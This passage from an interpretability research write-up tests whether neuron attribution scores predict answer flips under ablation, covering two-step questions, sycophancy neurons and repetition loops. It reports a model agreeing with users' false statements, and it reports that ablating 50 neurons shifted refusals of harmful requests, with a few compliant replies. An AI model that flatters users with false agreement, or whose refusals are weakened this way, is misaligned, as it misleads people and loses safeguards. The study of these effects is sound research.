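Precision is 60%, because 30 of the 50 predicted flips happened. Recall is 75%, because the scores predicted 30 of the 40 actual flips. Overall accuracy is 85%, only five percentage points higher than predicting no flips at all, which would give 80%.

Calibration compares the number of predicted and measured flips in each row. The predictions are close when the margin is below 1, with 30 flips predicted and 28 measured. At larger margins the predictions are too high, which could mean that the slope is below 1.

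The original margin is also a useful baseline. Predicting a flip whenever the margin is below 1 would give 40 predicted flips, 28 of them correct, so precision and recall would both be 70%. In this example, the signed scores do not clearly improve on this rule, which ignores the neurons. Checking whether the new token is the predicted one is also useful, since a flip to "Mufasa" does not confirm a prediction of "Simba".

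### How little has been tested

Published work has hardly tested whether gradient scores predict flips on held-out prompts. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of a closely related quantity in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced some of the chosen experts and predicted the change in the difference between the correct answer's logit and its strongest rival's. Their best method had an average error of 0.01 to 0.06 logits, depending on the model and dataset. But they scored predictions of the size of the change, not of whether the answer changed, and they kept the same rival throughout.

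Changes in routing may also cause unexpected flips. Replacing an expert can change which experts later routers select, and the logits then jump in a way that derivatives may not capture. When Xu and colleagues held the later selections fixed in Qwen3.6, the error of a second-order estimate fell from 0.055 to 0.0002. Ablating a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model could cause the same kind of jump.

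Oskin measured whether the model's answer changed, but used direct scores to rank components rather than to predict each outcome. The test covered 115 predictions to which the model had given a probability of at least 0.3. Removing the 128 top-ranked components changed nearly all of them, while removing random components changed at most 5%. Among the predictions that changed, the median number of components that had to be removed was 13.

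Ablating more components doesn't always flip more answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B while the model judges whether statements are true. The flip rate rose to 31% with the 96 most important features ablated, then fell to 10% with all 126 ablated. The paper attributes the recovery to lower-ranked features with inconsistent signs. A sum of signed attribution scores can predict such a recovery.

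### Twelve neurons and two-step questions

Yavuz's second study has the most detailed measurements of flips. It follows up an example from Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change.

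The study used 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" To answer "Paris", a model first has to identify France. For each model, Yavuz kept the questions that it answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 over the intermediate answer, if it also got both steps right when asked them separately. This left 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

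For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons by their measured and estimated effects, as in the study of capital cities, but measured effects only for the 300 neurons with the highest gradient estimates. Yavuz patched the chosen neurons at the last token of the prompt, replacing their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, and measured the effect of patching each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

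| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated text starts with the intermediate answer | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons patched | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
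| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A flip in this table means the intermediate answer's logit exceeded the correct answer's. The smallest flipping subsets cover only the questions on which the whole group caused a flip. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Some generated answers show why comparing the correct answer with a single competitor isn't enough to predict whether the answer changes. When asked where the scientist who developed the theory of relativity was born, the patched Qwen model began its answer with "Albert Einstein" instead of "Germany". The output measure compared "Germany" with "Einstein", but the text began with "Albert". In another test, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons chosen separately for each question. When asked where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, Qwen then answered "France", which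 was neither the correct answer, Italy, nor the intermediate one, Leonardo.

Zeroing was also less likely than patching to produce the intermediate answer. Qwen's text started with that answer on 6 of 11 questions after zeroing, compared with 9 after patching. Across the three models, patching raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1, compared with 2.7 for zeroing. Both lowered the correct answer's logit. The flip counts in the table therefore don't measure how often zero ablation would change the answer.

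The additive fits are encouraging, but they don't test gradient scores. Yavuz added up the measured effects of patching single neurons, so the only errors in the fits come from combining neurons. A prediction from gradients would also have an error in each neuron's estimated effect. With a slope of 0.78, the drops measured for single neurons have to add up to about 28% more than the margin before we should expect the answer to change.

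The slopes are below 1 even though Yavuz found a clear interaction in only 22 of 2,112 pairs. Many small interactions with the same sign could explain this. They would have been easy to miss because rounding noise was as large as 0.5 logits.

### How the margin affects which neurons seem necessary

In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This was much more common when the original margin was small. When the full group flipped the answer, such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases with margins below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with larger margins. In the four cases where the full group did not flip the answer, the margin was at least 4.6. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact counts are exploratory.

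Simple arithmetic would produce this pattern. Suppose ablating six neurons lowers the margin by 1 for each neuron ablated. If the margin starts at 2.5, ablating any three flips the answer, so the six can be split into two halves that are each enough for a flip. If it starts at 3.5, a flip takes four neurons, and any two sets of four must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, so whether a particular neuron seems necessary may depend mostly on the margin.

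The effects carried over well to other wordings of the same question, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 across subsets, but poorly to different questions. The median drop was between 152% and 189% of the margin on a group's own question and 9% to 18% on others, so predicting flips on a new question requires new scores.

### A single "say a capital" neuron

Arora and colleagues found that changing a single neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can change the model's answer. They asked the model 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Using RelP scores, they found a cluster of neurons that seemed to promote capitals, and this neuron had the highest score in the cluster. They multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could change the top output from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

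The first-order prediction for multiplying an activation by α is

predicted drop = (1 − α) · signed score

Multiplying a neuron's activation by 0 is zero ablation, and multiplying it by 2 is predicted to raise F by as much as ablation lowers it. If the margin between capital and state is 3 and a neuron contributes 2 of that, the predicted margin stays between 1 and 5 for any factor from 0 to 2, so the model's answer should not change.

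Arora and colleagues' scores can't be used this way, because they measured the output as the sum of the five highest logits. If the capital and the state are both among the five, a neuron that raises one and lowers the other equally gets a score of zero, although it has a large effect on the margin. The reported result also covers the whole range of factors, so it doesn't show how many answers zero ablation alone would change.

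### Stepwise changes in agreement with false statements

Liu and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave Qwen3.5-2B 16 prompts containing false statements and ablated the highest-ranked neurons one after another.

| Neurons ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements corrected, out of 16 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

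Most of the change came when Liu and colleagues added the second and fifth neurons to the ablation. Ablating the first neuron alone changed one answer and ablating the second alone changed two, but ablating both changed five. Their joint effect was superadditive, meaning larger than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons cooperate.

The number of flips can be superadditive even when the neurons don't interact. Suppose five prompts have margins of 0.4, 0.55, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Ablating one neuron lowers every margin by 0.5 and flips one answer. Ablating another lowers every margin by 0.6 and flips two. Ablating both lowers every margin by 1.1 and flips all five, even though the drops in margin are additive. Steps can also arise without interaction, when one neuron has a large effect or several prompts have similar margins. To tell whether the neurons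 interact, we would need the drops in margin as well as the number of flips.

The researchers repeated the experiment on five random sets of 8 of the 16 prompts. The average number of corrections fell from 5.6 to 1.8 with two neurons ablated and to zero with five. This confirms the first drop, but an average of zero is hard to reconcile with the four corrections that remained in the full set. The researchers may have scored the two experiments differently.

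On 200 other prompts with false statements, ablating 10 neurons lowered the correction rate from 51.5% to zero. Doubling the activations of 10 neurons raised it from 52% to 88%. Signed scores would predict at least the direction of both effects.

The same neurons had a different effect when the false statement came later in the conversation. In this test, the model first answered a factual question correctly, and the user then questioned the answer and suggested a wrong one. The model accepted the wrong answer on 36.7% of 30 questions, and on none after the researchers ablated 20 neurons. The researchers suggest that these neurons make the model question earlier statements, whether the user's false one or its own correct answer. Attribution scores from one kind of conversation could therefore predict the wrong change in another.

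### From the first token to the whole response

Ablation also produced self-contradictory answers. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the unmodified Qwen3.5-2B disagreed and named Paris. With 10 neurons ablated, it began with "Yes, that is correct", but then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France. A prediction that "Yes" would overtake "No" would have been right about the first token but not about the answer as a whole. The logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes" rose from −4.55 at the fourth token to +4.02 at the seventh.

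The first token can mislead in other ways:

- **Different wording.** In Yavuz's study, zeroing neurons changed "Atlantic Ocean" to "The Atlantic Ocean". The first token changed, but the answer did not.
- **A token with two uses.** *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article and not the chosen option.
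- **Answers of several tokens.** *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) edits models' internal states on questions that they had answered wrongly. The edit produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

For harmful requests, the first token usually predicts the model's behavior well. Liu and colleagues found that the sign of their logit gap matched the generated behavior on 94% to 100% of prompts in three model families. Ablation can make the first token less predictive. When they ablated 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the form of the response changed on 80% of 520 harmful requests, most often from a standard refusal to a warning that the act was illegal. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. In their smaller test, 12 of 14 answers changed, and some of those may therefore also have been warnings.

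We can extend the flip rule to a whole greedy response by applying it at every token. We run the unablated model on the prompt and its original response to get a margin and a predicted drop at each position. The text stays the same only if no position flips. Otherwise, the ablated model's text should diverge at the first predicted flip. Predictions for later positions no longer apply, because the ablated model continues from different text.

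Small risks add up over a long response. If each of 100 tokens has an independent 1% chance of flipping, there is a 63% chance that at least one flips. But different text can be equally good. Du and colleagues found that changing the number format left only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's programs identical, yet 97.6% had the same test outcome. On school math problems, the same change altered whether the final answer was correct in 19% of cases. Predicting whether the exact text changes is therefore a poor substitute for testing the answer.

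### Confirming scored neurons by generating full responses

Some behaviors appear only after hundreds of tokens. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* studies Gemma 4 models that start repeating themselves when they write long lists. When asked to list all 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, filled entries 48 to 88 with "Volans". No single margin describes this failure, and the greedy rule doesn't apply either, because the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

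The researchers recorded a looping response, scored neurons by gradient times activation on the probability of the looping tokens, and tried edits to the highest-scoring ones. They judged each edit by generating complete responses, which mattered because the scores were unstable. In two of the models, scores from different loops on the same prompt had average rank correlations of only 0.06 and 0.12. In E2B, ablating a whole layer affected the looping token most in layers 13 to 15, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12.

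One edit did much worse on held-out prompts. Reversing the sign of one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 responses used to choose it. On 96 held-out responses, the edit stopped five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four, and fewer responses reached a natural end.

The final edits to all four Gemma models worked better, reducing loops from 46 to 12 in 384 held-out responses. The edits ranged from two neurons in E2B to 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model, and in one model the researchers switched off three experts instead. The evidence that the scores found the right components is mixed, because in that model and in one setting of E2B, some random edits of the same size worked about as well. Stopping a loop also didn't guarantee a better answer. After the two-neuron edit, E2B's average coverage of held-out lists with known entries fell from 80% to 70%.
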